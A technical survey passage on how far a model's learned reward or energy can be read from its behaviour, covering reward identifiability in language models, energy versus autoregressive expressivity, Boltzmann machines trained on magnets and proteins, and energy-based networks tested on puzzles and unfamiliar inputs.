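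The constant for each prompt also prevents comparisons between prompts. Suppose one prompt asks the robot to deliver medicine and another asks it to deliver pizza. The probabilities rank the possible routes for each errand, but they don't show which errand the robot prefers, because it never chooses between prompts. To find out, an inspector would have to write a single prompt that offers both errands and see which one the robot picks.

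The scale of the reward also can't be recovered without knowing β. A lawn penalty of 2 with β = 1 produces exactly the same behavior as a penalty of 1 with β = 0.5. The probabilities determine only the reward divided by β, so an inspector can find that the lawn penalty is twice the night-travel penalty but can't find the absolute size of either. Nor can an inspector directly compare the sizes of penalties in two robots trained with different values of β.

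Training data also leave some of a model's scores undetermined. If every training text begins with "a", the loss does not depend on what the model would write after "b", and two models with equally good losses can give "ba" and "bb" quite different relative scores. The same is true of any prompt unlike those in training. An inspector can read a trained network's scores for such prompts as easily as any others, but they depend on how that particular network extrapolates and can't be inferred from the training data or the loss.

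Stronger assumptions allow a stronger read-out. Tan and Hong consider a model that repeatedly revises its own answers. They assume that the reward for a revision is the improvement in some underlying quality, and that the pre-trained model moves between answers in a roughly reversible way. The ratio between the chance of revising answer f into g and the chance of the opposite revision then depends only on a potential V:

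log(T(g | f) / T(f | g)) = V(f) − V(g).

An inspector could estimate V by counting revisions, and could also check the assumptions, since they require these log-ratios to add up to zero around any closed loop of answers. A real model may fail this check, just as the arrows of a diffusion model may not come from any energy. Even if a model passes, V does not measure quality alone, because in Tan and Hong's derivation it also includes a normalising term and how common an answer is in the training data.

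### How far different evidence determines a reward

Language models are one case of a general problem in reward learning, where researchers try to infer a reward from behaviour or from people's judgements. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows which rewards remain possible after unlimited evidence of various kinds. It assumes a finite environment and an agent that acts forever and discounts later rewards. The reward can depend on the current state, the action and the next state.

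Besides potential shaping, they identify a freedom that arises when an action has random results. Suppose that crossing a lawn carries an average penalty of 1 for the robot and that half of all lawns are wet. The penalty might be 1 on every lawn, or 0 on dry lawns and 2 on wet ones. If the robot cannot tell beforehand whether a lawn will be wet, its choices depend only on the average, so we cannot use them to work out the separate penalties for wet and dry lawns.

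| Unlimited evidence | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
| Exact choice probabilities of an agent that favours better actions by a known β | Potential shaping; the split between random results |
| Recordings of that agent's behaviour | The same, and rewards in situations that nobody can reach |
| The full policy of a perfectly optimal agent | Any change that keeps the best actions best |
| Exact total reward of each complete run | Shaping that is zero at every start; unreachable situations |
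| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Shaping that is equal at every start; unreachable situations |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Only rewards for impossible transitions |
| Consistent choices between gambles over complete runs | Shaping that is equal at every start; the scale; unreachable situations |

A language model belongs in the top row. Its inspector has better data than someone watching an animal or a person, because the network outputs its exact probabilities for any text and nobody has to estimate them from a limited sample. When the model only writes text, adding a token always has the same result, so there are no random outcomes to account for. If β is also known, potential shaping is the only ambiguity left in the objective over the texts the model can write. This agrees with the calculation for the two-letter model.

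Raters who sometimes make mistakes provide more information than raters who never do. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters who choose the path over the lawn 73 per cent of the time reveal a reward gap of 1, and raters who choose it 88 per cent of the time reveal a gap of 2. Raters who never err would choose the path every time in both cases, so their answers reveal which option has the higher reward but not the size of the gap. Skalse and colleagues caution that this advantage depends on the errors having exactly the assumed form, which real human errors are unlikely to have.

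The table also shows why each prompt has a separate constant. In Skalse and colleagues' setting, raters may compare runs with different starting points, and these comparisons constrain how rewards from different starting points relate to one another. In direct preference optimisation, raters compare only responses to the same prompt. Even if they compared across prompts, a language model's response probabilities could not store the result, though a separate reward model could.

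Much of this ambiguity is harmless if the aim is to train another agent for the same environment, because two rewards that differ only by potential shaping have the same best behaviour. Auditors usually have the harder task of predicting how a model will act in circumstances its developers did not test.

Skalse and colleagues prove a discouraging result about using a learned reward in a new environment. Suppose the evidence from one environment doesn't settle how an action's reward is divided among its possible random results. If those results have different probabilities in a second environment, then for any average value one picks, some reward that fits all the evidence gives the action that value there. For example, if every lawn in a new town is wet, the robot's behaviour in the old town is compatible with a penalty of 0, 2 or 200 for crossing a lawn in the new one. The theorem assumes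 that rewards can depend on the state that follows an action. The result matters for language models that act as agents, because a website or program may respond to the same action in different ways.

They suggest reducing the ambiguity with evidence from several environments. If a robot has worked in both a wet town and a dry one, an observer can infer the two lawn costs separately. More generally, two sources of evidence reduce the ambiguity when each rules out rewards that the other allows. An auditor can produce such evidence by placing one model in many environments that differ in the suspected feature, as in the maze with blue doors.

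### Size, cost and readable form

The conversion theorem doesn't limit the size of the networks, and *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) showed that their sizes can differ enormously. Its example uses texts made up of a logical formula followed by variable values that make it true. A short program can check such a text, so an energy model can give a positive weight to every correct text and zero to the rest.

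An autoregressive model of the same texts would have to predict the first value after seeing only the formula. For any formula F and a new first variable A, the statement "A is false, or F holds" always has a solution, because A can be false. But A can be true only if F has a solution, so the probability that the first value is "true" is above zero exactly when F has one. A model that predicted this probability correctly would therefore solve the satisfiability problem, a standard example of a problem whose answers are easy to check but apparently hard to find.

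Lin and colleagues conclude that no autoregressive model can match this energy model on texts of every length unless its running time or number of parameters grows faster than any polynomial in the length. They assume that NP is not contained in P/poly, which means that programs of moderate size cannot quickly solve every problem in NP, even with the best possible stored data for each input length. Most complexity theorists believe this, but nobody has proved it.

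Under the same assumption, no compact autoregressive model even approximates all the next-token probabilities to within a constant factor. Any compact autoregressive model that gives every correct text a positive probability also ranks some incorrect text at least as high as some correct one. These results concern the hardest cases as texts grow longer, and they don't establish that ordinary prose or preferences have this structure.

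Every compact autoregressive model, by contrast, is also a compact energy model, so energy models are more expressive for a given size. In Lin and colleagues' pilot experiments, however, energy models predicted new text less well than comparable autoregressive models. The residual form, which multiplies a trained autoregressive model by a learned correction for the whole text, gave a small but significant improvement with both architectures and all three datasets the researchers tried.

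An autoregressive model can get around the limit by writing hidden text before its answer, as models that reason step by step do. But the probability of an answer is then a sum over every piece of hidden reasoning that could have led to it, and there are far too many to add up. This makes the answer's exact probability and log-ratio hard to compute, though the exact probability of one particular chain of reasoning together with its answer is still easy to compute.

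| Operation | Autoregressive | Energy-based | Autoregressive with hidden reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two given answers | Cheap | Cheap | Expensive |
| Find the exact probability of a given answer | Cheap | Expensive | Expensive |
| Draw a sample | Cheap | Expensive | Cheap |

For an auditor, the middle row is an advantage of ordinary language models. An auditor worried that a language model might output a certain dangerous command can compute the probability of that exact command in one pass through the network. With an energy model, the auditor can tell only whether the command is more or less likely than some other text, and would need to estimate the partition function to know whether to expect it once in a hundred runs or once in a billion. Finding the total probability of all dangerous commands takes a lot of computation with either model, because it requires a sum over many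 texts or a large number of samples.

If texts can have any length, an energy model may not define probabilities. *Your Autoregressive Generative Model Can be Better* (2022) states that any function that returns a single number can serve as an energy if its partition function is finite. With two letters and an energy of 0.8 per letter, the total weight of all texts of a given length shrinks by about 10 per cent with each added letter, so the sum over all lengths is finite. With an energy of 0.6 per letter, the weight grows by about 10 per cent each time, so the sum is infinite. For a neural network, it is hard to tell from the parameters whether the sum is finite. Blondel and colleagues avoid the problem by setting a maximum length.

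The satisfiability example is also a good argument for using energies as explanations. The rule "the values make the formula true" is short, while any procedure that writes correct texts one symbol at a time is apparently long and complicated. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) compares this to linguistics in the 1990s, when Optimality Theory replaced elaborate step-by-step procedures for building word forms with simpler descriptions of what those procedures seemed designed to achieve. Where such a short description exists, it would be a much better read-out than a list of next-token probabilities.

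The conversion does not produce that description, because the energy it gives for a trained language model still takes the whole network to compute. The satisfiability energy is short because Lin and colleagues wrote it. Like a network trained on the queens puzzle, a network trained on solved formulas might learn a far longer rule or a wrong one.

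## Boltzmann machines tested against known structure

A Boltzmann machine's energy is a short formula, so people can read its learned parameters one at a time. Physicists and biologists have done so, sometimes with machines trained on data whose true structure they knew.

### Inferring couplings from samples

The simplest Boltzmann machine has only visible units, each representing something in the data. With units coded as −1 or +1, its energy is that of the Ising model, in which physicists describe a magnet as spins that point up or down. The weight between two spins is their coupling, and a positive coupling favours states in which they agree. Physicists usually start from the couplings and calculate how the spins behave. The inverse Ising problem is to find the couplings and biases from observed states. Training this machine solves that problem by adjusting the couplings and biases until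 the machine's average for each unit, and for each product of two units, matches the average in the data.

Two spins can be correlated without being coupled. Suppose three spins stand in a row, with a coupling of 1 between neighbours and none between the two ends. The ends still tend to agree, because each tends to agree with the middle spin, and their correlation is tanh(1)² = 0.58. A Boltzmann machine fitted to enough records of all three spins will give the ends a coupling of zero.

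A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a compact shape, and positions that touch in the folded shape tend to mutate together as the protein evolves. Nguyen and colleagues describe a bacterial protein in which only about half of the 20 most correlated pairs of positions were close together. Couplings fitted to the same protein sequences gave considerably fewer false contacts.

For a given coding of the units, no two sets of couplings and biases produce the same probabilities, so unlimited data from such a machine would determine them all. Fitting them is hard because each training step needs averages over every possible state, and 64 spins have about 10¹⁹ states, so engineers estimate the averages from random samples. When some data are missing, training also needs averages over the missing values, which are intractable too. The method in *Effective Method for Inverse Ising Problem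 under Missing Observations* (Sekimoto and Yasuda, 2025) approximates both sets of averages more accurately than an earlier method did.

This repair is impossible if a variable was never recorded. Without the middle spin, a machine fitted to the two ends would give them a coupling of 0.66, which reproduces their correlation even though no direct link between them exists. Nguyen and colleagues raise the same possibility for recordings of neurons, which also receive signals from unmeasured cells.

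### Summing out the hidden units

Hidden units put such unrecorded variables into the model on purpose. A restricted Boltzmann machine has one layer of visible units v and one layer of hidden units h, with connections only between the layers:

E(v, h) = −Σ bⱼvⱼ − Σ cᵢhᵢ − Σ wᵢⱼhᵢvⱼ.

To find the energy of a visible state alone, an inspector has to sum over everything the hidden units could be doing. This is easy because the hidden units are not connected to one another, so each can have its own sum. If hidden unit i receives the total input xᵢ = cᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼvⱼ, its two states contribute exp(xᵢ) + exp(−xᵢ), which equals 2cosh(xᵢ). Multiplying these factors together and taking the negative logarithm gives

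E(v) = −Σ bⱼvⱼ − Σ log 2cosh(cᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼvⱼ).

Gu and Zhang (2022), in *Thermodynamics of the Ising model encoded in restricted Boltzmann machines*, call this the visible energy.

Take two visible units and one hidden unit, with both weights equal to 1 and no biases.

| Visible units | Input to the hidden unit | Visible energy |
|---|---|---|
| Both +1 or both −1 | 2 or −2 | −2.02 |
| One of each | 0 | −0.69 |

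The gap is 1.33. A direct coupling J between the visible units would produce a gap of 2J, so the hidden unit has the same effect as a coupling of 0.66. The hidden unit corresponds to the unrecorded middle spin in the row of three.

If both weights change to −1, the visible energies stay the same, because cosh(−x) = cosh(x), but a hidden value of +1 now goes with two visible units that are down instead of up. Weights of 2 and 0.70 also give a coupling of 0.66. The probabilities therefore determine the interactions between visible units but not the hidden weights, much as they determine the gap between two complete texts but not the reward for each token.

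With more visible units, the hidden layer also creates interactions among three or more of them. One hidden unit connected to four visible units by weights of 1 gives each pair a coupling of 0.41 and adds a four-way term of −0.25. *Learning Degenerate Manifolds of Frustrated Magnets with Boltzmann Machines* (2025) relies on such terms to model magnets with complicated correlations. *Activation Functions, Statistics and Learning of Higher-Order Interactions in Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2026) extends the conversion to hidden units with other activation functions. The conversion produces an explicit list of interactions, from single-unit terms up to one that involves all the visible units. For 64 units the full list has about 10¹⁹ entries, so people can read it only if nearly all of them are close to zero.

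This list, like the robot's biases and weights, depends on how the units are coded. In *Higher-order interactions in statistical physics and machine learning*, Beentjes and Khamseh (2020) study a magnet that has only four-way interactions when its spins are coded as −1 or +1. When they recode the spins as 0 or 1, the same magnet also has single, pairwise and three-way terms.

### Machines trained on simulated magnets

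In *Machine learning determination of dynamical parameters*, Cossu, Del Debbio and colleagues (2018) tested whether a restricted Boltzmann machine recovers known couplings. They simulated square grids of spins in which only neighbours interact, trained a separate machine on 100,000 states at each temperature, and calculated the couplings from the trained weights. The machines received no information about which spins were neighbours.

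Their read-out compares four states of a pair of spins while all the other spins are off. Beentjes and Khamseh later derived it more simply, as

J = ⅛ log [p(1,1) p(0,0) / (p(1,0) p(0,1))].

The factor of ⅛ comes from the coding and from counting each pair twice. The partition function and the visible biases cancel, leaving a short expression in the hidden units' weights and biases. The correct value is 1/(2T) for neighbouring pairs at temperature T and zero for all other pairs.

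| Machine | What the read-out gave |
|---|---|
| 8×8 grid, 64 hidden units, temperatures 1.8 to 3.0 | Neighbour couplings match the truth within error; the rest lie around zero |
| 16×16 grid, 256 hidden units, temperature 1.8 | 0.258 ± 0.017 for neighbours, against a true value of about 0.28 |
| 16×16 grid, 144 hidden units | Correct neighbour structure, plus false couplings of around 0.15 |

The 8×8 result is strong because the grid has 128 neighbouring pairs and 1,888 others, and the temperatures ran from an ordered phase, in which most spins align, to a disordered one. The 16×16 machines were still improving when the researchers stopped training them. False long-range couplings also appeared midway through training on the smaller grid and later faded, so the ones in the 144-unit machine might have faded too.

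These errors come from the training, not the read-out. The formula is exact for any machine, and the 144-unit machine did assign energy to pairs that do not interact in the simulated magnet, which is the kind of difference an audit looks for. At some of the higher temperatures, the read-out also showed three-way interactions that the magnet does not have, and Cossu and colleagues could not explain them.

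They also trained a machine on a chain of six spins, which has only 64 states, so they could compare its whole energy function with the true one. The two should differ only by a constant. The average difference was −10.56, with a standard deviation of 0.55 across states. An error of 0.55 in an energy gap changes the relative probability of two states by a factor of about 1.7, so a machine can reproduce the overall pattern and still be noticeably wrong about the probabilities of particular states.

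Outside simulations, nobody knows the true couplings. Beentjes and Khamseh estimate them directly from the data by counting how often each of the four states of a pair of spins occurs, which gives an inspector independent estimates to compare with the machine's. With 10,000 samples at a temperature of 2.2, and knowing which spins are neighbours, their method could estimate every neighbour coupling and about 83 per cent of the others. A restricted Boltzmann machine does not train well on so few samples. Without knowledge of the neighbours, counting needed eight million samples at a temperature of 3.0, because states with all the other spins off are rare in a disordered magnet. At that temperature, the restricted Boltzmann machine did well with 100,000.

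If the energy includes a term for three units, a model fitted without such terms can also show a coupling between two units that have none. Detecting these higher-order terms takes a lot of data. Beentjes and Khamseh recovered the average four-way interaction to within about 10 per cent from a million samples, but half a million were too few.

Gu and Zhang trained machines on much larger magnets, with 4,096 spins in two or three dimensions. The hidden units' weights reflected the state of the magnet. At low temperatures most of a unit's weights had the same sign, and near the transition between order and disorder the weights varied most from unit to unit. But training assigned the hidden code for a given visible state at random, as one would expect if the data do not determine the hidden weights. Some of the machines also learned an overall bias. About 60 per cent of the training states happened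 to point mostly down, but the simulated magnet has no preferred direction. An inspector who read the biases correctly would therefore still be wrong to conclude that it has one.

### What hidden units matched in proteins

The data only partly determine the hidden weights, but a penalty on dense weights can favour solutions that people understand. In *Learning protein constitutive motifs from sequence data*, Tubiana, Cocco and Monasson (2019) trained restricted Boltzmann machines on 20 families of related proteins. Each visible unit represented a position in the protein chain and took one of 21 values, for the 20 amino acids and a gap. The penalty pushed most weights to zero, so each hidden unit responded to a few amino acids at a few positions.

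One family was the Kunitz domain, a short protein segment that blocks enzymes such as trypsin. The researchers trained a machine with 100 hidden units on 8,062 versions of it and interpreted five units in detail. One unit responded to opposite electric charges at positions 45 and 49, which touch in the folded protein. Another distinguished sequences with a chemical bridge between positions 11 and 35 from the minority without one, most of which came from nematode worms. A third had large weights in the loop that binds to trypsin. Earlier laboratory experiments had shown that mutations in this loop can destroy or create the ability to block the enzyme.

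A fourth unit picked out a cluster of closely related sequences, all versions of one protein found mostly in mammals. The unit probably reflects shared ancestry more than function. Its weights are as visible as those of the other units, and the researchers identified it by checking the similarity of the sequences that activated it.

For the WW domain, which binds to other proteins, two hidden units sorted the sequences into three clusters. The clusters matched the binding types that experimenters had measured for individual sequences. In one well-studied WW protein, a single mutation known to switch the binding type also moved the sequence towards the cluster for the new type.

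Tubiana and colleagues chose which units to present partly for their sparse weights and partly for their agreement with published findings. The examples therefore show that some hidden units have a biological meaning, but not what proportion do. The researchers say that the significance of some features remains unclear.

Real proteins don't come with a complete set of known answers to check a model against, so the researchers also used an artificial protein. A lattice protein is a chain of 27 amino acids that folds onto a 3×3×3 cube in one of 103,406 ways, and a computer can calculate the exact probability of each fold. The researchers trained a Boltzmann machine on sequences that fold into one chosen shape with a probability above 0.99. Several hidden units matched contacts in that shape. However, one unit also favoured charges of the same sign at positions 1 and 26, which are far apart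 in the chosen shape. These positions are neighbours in a competing shape, where like charges repel each other and make that fold less likely. Someone who assumed that linked positions must touch would misinterpret this unit even if they read its weights correctly.

### Turning hidden units up and down

Tubiana and colleagues then fixed one or two hidden units at chosen values and let the machine sample sequences. This steers what the machine produces without changing its weights or learned energy, and it tests whether a unit has the effect that people attribute to it.

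In the lattice protein, the researchers fixed two hidden units that stood for different sets of contacts. The resulting sequences had the intended features, including combinations absent from the training data. They still folded correctly, with folding probabilities comparable to those of the training sequences. These probabilities were higher when the researchers duplicated the hidden units, which makes sampling favour the sequences that are most probable under the model.

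Working with real protein families, the researchers designed Kunitz domains that lack the chemical bridge, as some nematode versions do, but carry the pattern of the mammalian protein. No natural sequence combines these two features. The machine assigned the designs probabilities similar to those of natural sequences. The researchers did not make the proteins, and they called for experiments to test whether such designs work.

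Sparse weights helped with this kind of control because changing one unit affected only a few positions. However, the sparsity penalty used for the WW domain was stronger than the one that best predicted unseen sequences, so the machine predicted them slightly less well. Stronger penalties also made the machines worse at predicting which positions touch, and if the penalty was too strong, the machine could no longer model the family.

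The hidden units that Tubiana and colleagues interpreted were stable when the model was retrained on part of the data. Braghetto, Orlandini and Baiesi (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning of Amino Acid Patterns in Proteins*, ran a stricter test on a smaller problem. They trained 30 machines from random starting weights on stretches of five amino acids from the ends of helices and sheets, two common protein structures. Nearly all the machines with up to three hidden units for helices, or two for sheets, learned the same units. With more units, the machines learned different ones, though the extra units barely improved the fit. An interpretation of a hidden unit in a larger machine may therefore apply only to that training run.

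### Predictions taken to the laboratory

Christensen, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *Lipid discovery enabled by sequence statistics and machine learning*, used a Boltzmann machine's hidden units to decide which bacterium to study. They wanted to know which versions of MprF, an enzyme that attaches amino acids to the fatty molecules in bacterial membranes, can modify molecules that contain sugar. From 300 hidden units, they picked two with sparse, large weights in the region where earlier docking experiments had placed the fatty molecule. These two units separated an enzyme known to modify a sugar-containing molecule from two enzymes not known to do so.

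The researchers then chose *Enterococcus dispar*, a bacterium whose enzyme fell on the same side as the first one despite being only distantly related in sequence. In the laboratory it made the expected product, along with a previously undescribed lipid. This is good evidence for the read-out, because the prediction came before the measurement. But Christensen and colleagues write that without the docking evidence, their justification for relying on these two units out of 300 would have been weak.

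In *Computational design of novel Cas9 PAM-interacting domains using evolution-based modelling*, Malbranke, Rostain and colleagues (2023) trained a Boltzmann machine on 1,071 natural sequences of the domain that the gene-editing protein Cas9 uses to recognise a short DNA motif. Of these sequences, 154 came with a predicted motif. They tested 71 designs in bacteria, of which 21 worked and six worked better than the original. Some functional designs differed from the original at about 50 positions, a fifth of the domain.

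This success is weaker evidence that people can interpret a learned energy, because a Boltzmann machine can be a useful design tool even if nobody can interpret its hidden units. The search moved through the whole hidden representation instead of adjusting units with known meanings, and a separate physical model of protein stability helped guide it.

### What changes with depth

The read-outs depended first on having a single hidden layer. With 100 hidden units in one layer, the visible energy needs 100 separate terms. If a second hidden layer connects to the first, the units in the first layer are no longer independent, and an exact sum may have to cover all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of their states. Beentjes and Khamseh note that their formula applies to such machines only after the hidden variables have been summed out.

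Many modern energy-based models avoid this problem because a deep network computes E(x) directly, without random hidden units. An inspector can then measure the interaction between any two inputs by running the network on four configurations, but the result may depend on the rest of the input. For example, two pixels might attract each other in a dark image and repel each other in a bright one, which no short table of couplings would describe. The other spins made no difference in the simulated magnets because the true energy contained only pairwise terms.

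The visible variables in these studies also had meanings that people already knew. For example, position 12 of a Kunitz domain is a physical place on a molecule, and a biologist can look up what happens there. As with the labelled preferences in active inference, this advantage disappears when a network works from camera images, because a coupling between two pixels has no such meaning.

Engineers can also penalise dense weights in a deep network. In the protein machines, this helped because each hidden unit's few remaining weights connected it directly to named positions. A unit higher up in a deep network would instead connect to a few other hidden units, which the inspector would have to interpret first. The hidden weights could also still vary, so a second training run might give the units different roles.

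In nearly every convincing case, the researchers could check their interpretation of the machine against something outside it: the simulated couplings, the exact folding probabilities, mutation experiments or a new laboratory measurement. Such checks are also possible for deep models, but a network's preferences are harder to look up than a protein's contacts. Researchers who want a known answer for a deep model usually have to arrange one in advance, for example by training it on a puzzle whose rules they can write down.

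## Deep energy networks tested on puzzles and unfamiliar inputs

Puzzles are a good test for deep energy networks because anyone can check an answer against the written rules, and engineers can train the network on solved examples without giving it those rules. An inspector can then compare the low-energy answers with those the rules allow, and look for the rules inside the network.

### How an Energy-Based Reasoner solves a puzzle

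*Energy-Based Reasoners* (Chen, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) describes a small network that solves puzzles by lowering a learned energy. The energy E(z; x) depends on the puzzle x and on a latent state z, which has one vector for each cell. A simple readout turns each vector into a digit, so z encodes a draft answer. Two transformer blocks process z and x together, a final layer gives each cell a number, and the energy is the sum of these numbers.

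To solve a puzzle, the network starts from a random z and repeatedly moves it downhill:

z ← z − α∇E(z; x),

where α is the step size. It also adds a little random noise at each step and rescales the vectors to a fixed length. When the gradient becomes small enough, z has reached a nearly flat place and the search stops. The researchers run several searches from different random starts, keep the final state with the lowest energy and decode it into an answer.

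The Sudoku version has 1.8 million parameters. Chen and colleagues trained it on 1,000 puzzles and 1,000 altered copies of each, then tested it on the 422,786 puzzles of a hard benchmark, Sudoku-Extreme. A single search solved 99.4 per cent of them, and taking the lowest-energy result of five searches solved 99.9 per cent. Stopping the search once the gradient was small cut the computation by a factor of about 11 with no loss of accuracy.

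When the researchers replaced descent on the energy with an update the network learned directly, the accuracy of a single search fell from 99 to 60 per cent. The energy steers this model, so someone who understood the energy would understand much of the model's behaviour.

The training loss, however, does not use the energy's value. One part compares the decoded answers near the end of a search with the correct solution. Another encourages the search to settle when its answer is right and to keep moving when it is wrong. Both depend only on the slopes that the search follows, so training does not determine how the energies of two different puzzles compare. Even within one puzzle, the relative depth of two valleys depends on all the slopes between them, including slopes in places no search visited during training. Tests are therefore needed to show whether low energy means a valid answer.

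### How well the energy ranks answers

On Sudoku-Extreme, searches that ended in a correct grid reached lower energies than searches that ended in a wrong one. Choosing the lowest-energy result found the correct grid more often than choosing the result with the smallest gradient, and nearly as often as an oracle with access to the solution. With eight searches per puzzle, about 340 puzzles remained unsolved, either because no search found the correct grid or because a wrong grid had the lowest energy. Chen and colleagues warn that searches can settle in spurious minima, low-energy points with wrong answers, but they do not report how often a wrong grid gets low energy.

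Their results for placing queens on a 10×10 board limit how common the problem can be there. The network has to complete a board missing seven to nine queens, and several completions may be valid. A single search gave a valid board 99.5 per cent of the time. Taking the lowest-energy result of 20 searches raised this to 99.99 per cent, an average of less than one failure in 6,513 test boards. So among the candidates the model produced, an invalid board almost never had the lowest energy.

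The 20 searches also found 92 per cent of the different solutions that they could have found, and 98 per cent on an 8×8 board. In a graph-colouring task, where linked points must have different colours, every selected answer was valid. The searches found 89 per cent of the colourings that 20 searches could have found on graphs with eight points, and 85 per cent on graphs with ten. Some ten-point graphs have more than 20 colourings, so the searches found only 54.5 per cent of all the colourings across the ten-point graphs. The energy therefore has low points at many valid answers, as expected if the network had learned something like the rules. This depended on how the researchers trained the network. When training compared each search with one stored solution instead of the nearest valid one, and followed only one search per puzzle, just 65 per cent of the answers on the 8×8 board were valid.

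An auditor would also want to know the energy of invalid answers that the model does not normally produce, such as a solved Sudoku grid with two digits swapped. Chen and colleagues report no such test. The test would need some care because the model assigns energy to the latent state, not to the grid. The readout uses only some directions of each vector, so many states with different energies decode to the same grid.

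For comparison, Zhao and Tang (2026), in *Energy-guided Recursive Model*, wrote the rules of several puzzles into an energy by hand and used it to choose among 128 candidate answers from another network. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved.

| Task | One candidate | Highest network confidence | Lowest written energy | Best possible choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 89.3 | 98.6 | 98.8 | 98.8 |
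| Five types of pencil puzzle | 68.4 | 80.7 | 88.0 | 88.0 |
| Mazes | 89.1 | 97.8 | 99.3 | 99.3 |

The written energy picked a correct answer whenever the pool contained one, as an energy with the right rules should. Zhao and Tang acknowledge that their experiments do not separate the energy's contribution from that of a plain rule checker. The network's learned confidence was almost as good on Sudoku but much worse on the pencil puzzles.

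### A learned preference for detours

Chen and colleagues examined their energy most directly on mazes, where the task is to find a shortest path. In one version of the network, each cell's contribution to the energy could be negative. The network learned negative contributions for cells on the path, so a detour could have lower energy than a shorter route. For example, if every path cell contributed −0.1, a 20-cell path would have an energy of −2 and a 30-cell path would have −3.

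The researchers changed the final layer so that no cell could contribute negative energy. Path cells then added more energy than open cells, which discouraged detours. This is a small but real example of inspecting a learned objective. The researchers examined the terms of the energy, found a preference that nobody intended, and used that finding to redesign the network.

This case was unusually easy because the preference was visible in the sign of one term per cell, and the researchers already knew that shorter paths were better. However, each cell's term can depend on the whole maze, because attention mixes information between cells. Chen and colleagues do not report how many mazes the first version solved, so it is hard to say how much the preference affected its answers. The corrected network found a shortest path in 94 per cent of mazes with one search. Choosing the lowest-energy result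 of five searches raised this only to 95 per cent.

### Energy-Based Transformers

An earlier design uses the same kind of descent for text, video and images. In *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to assign a single energy to a piece of text paired with a candidate prediction, which gives a probability to every possible next token. The model starts from a random prediction and lowers the energy by following its gradient for two or three steps. The training loss then compares the result with the token that came next.

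Training has to work backwards through these steps, which requires gradients of gradients. Gladstone and colleagues estimate that training with two steps takes 6.66 times as much computation as training a comparable ordinary transformer. Their largest models had about 800 million parameters, so the design is untested at the size of leading language models.

The model can also check its own predictions by refining several candidates and keeping the one with the lowest energy. This is similar to using a separate reward model to choose among a language model's responses. The researchers tested this on Dyck Languages, a benchmark of nested brackets unlike the training text. They measured the improvement in perplexity, a score that is lower when a model predicts text better.

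| Training method | More steps | More steps and lowest-energy choice |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 7.2% | 18.7% |
| Without random noise during descent | 17.2% | 17.0% |

Choosing among predictions by energy helped a lot with the full method. Without noise, following the energy downhill still improved the predictions, but choosing among them by energy didn't help. Gladstone and colleagues think that without noise, the descent explores only paths that lead directly to a minimum, which leaves the rest of the landscape poorly defined. The same network's energy can therefore guide a search well but rank the results poorly.

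Early in training, choosing among ten candidates occasionally gave worse predictions than choosing among two. Gladstone and colleagues suggest that the model had found an "adversarial" sample, which has low energy but is not a good prediction. A larger pool is more likely to contain one. For the same reason, Byrnes expects a planner to find plans whose learned cost is mistakenly low. The problem became less common as the model trained on more data, but Gladstone and colleagues do not count how many low-energy predictions were bad.

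Zhao and Tang tested an Energy-Based Transformer with 45 million parameters on 7.4 million tokens of ordinary web text. Choosing the lowest-energy candidate of eight lowered perplexity by 0.02 per cent, from 44.189 to 44.180, while averaging the candidates lowered it by 0.09 per cent. Perhaps the candidates were so similar that no method of choosing could have helped much. The result is compatible with the earlier one, because Gladstone and colleagues found larger gains on data further from the training text. Still, there is little evidence that the energy is useful for checking predictions of ordinary text.

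Points of low energy can also lie between good answers. When Gladstone and colleagues trained small models to draw images from captions, the images were often blurred. Hundreds of photographs may share a caption about a giraffe with a long neck, and training is meant to put each one at the bottom of a smooth valley. They think these valleys merge into one, whose lowest point is an average that looks like none of the photographs.

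### Energy on unfamiliar inputs

People could also use an energy to detect inputs unlike the training data, where they shouldn't rely on the model. This works only if unfamiliar inputs get high energy, and generative models have failed at this before. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) trained several kinds of model on photographs of animals and vehicles. The models gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to photographs like the ones they were trained on.

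Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2020), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, found that much of the difficulty in detecting unfamiliar images comes from these models' tendency to give smooth, simple images high likelihoods, whatever the images show. Detection improved greatly when they corrected for complexity, which they estimated from the size of the compressed image.

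An input can have high likelihood without being typical, even when the model is exactly right. Suppose a model describes lists of 100 independent numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The energy of a list is half the sum of its squares, so a list of zeros has energy 0, while a typical list has an energy of about 50. The list of zeros is the most probable point, but samples almost never come near it because vastly more lists lie at the typical distance from it. An inspector who treated low energy as a sign of familiarity would therefore judge the list of zeros to be the most familiar input.

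Gladstone and colleagues compared the energies of two pieces of text, one probably seen by the model in training and one random. The familiar text's tokens had consistently lower energies, and the researchers conclude that the models learn to "know what they don't know". Two sequences are too few to support this conclusion. Random text is also an easy case, since an ordinary language model would give it a low probability too. Unfamiliar but simple text, such as one word repeated many times, would be a closer parallel to the house numbers.

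As with the puzzles, training doesn't determine the difference in energy between two texts, so any regular pattern must come from how the network happens to generalise. In the study's other examples, words such as "the" and "but" had low energy, while "fox" and "problem" had higher energy. This suggests that energy largely reflects how predictable the next word is, which a language model's token probabilities already show.

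### Energies built from stored patterns

Some networks have an energy whose low points people can match to particular memories. A Hopfield network, an early relative of the Boltzmann machine, stores patterns as minima of its energy. If it starts from a damaged copy of a pattern, it moves downhill and usually restores the original. Zhao and Tang give the energy of the modern version as

E(q) = ½‖q‖² − τ log Σ exp(sim(q, m)/τ),

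where q is the current state, the sum runs over the stored patterns m, sim measures similarity, and τ controls how sharply the network distinguishes between patterns.

Suppose that the state is a single number, the stored patterns are +1 and −1, and similarity is the product of state and pattern.

| τ | Energy at +1 or −1 | Energy at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.50 | −0.14 |
| 2 | −1.13 | −1.39 |

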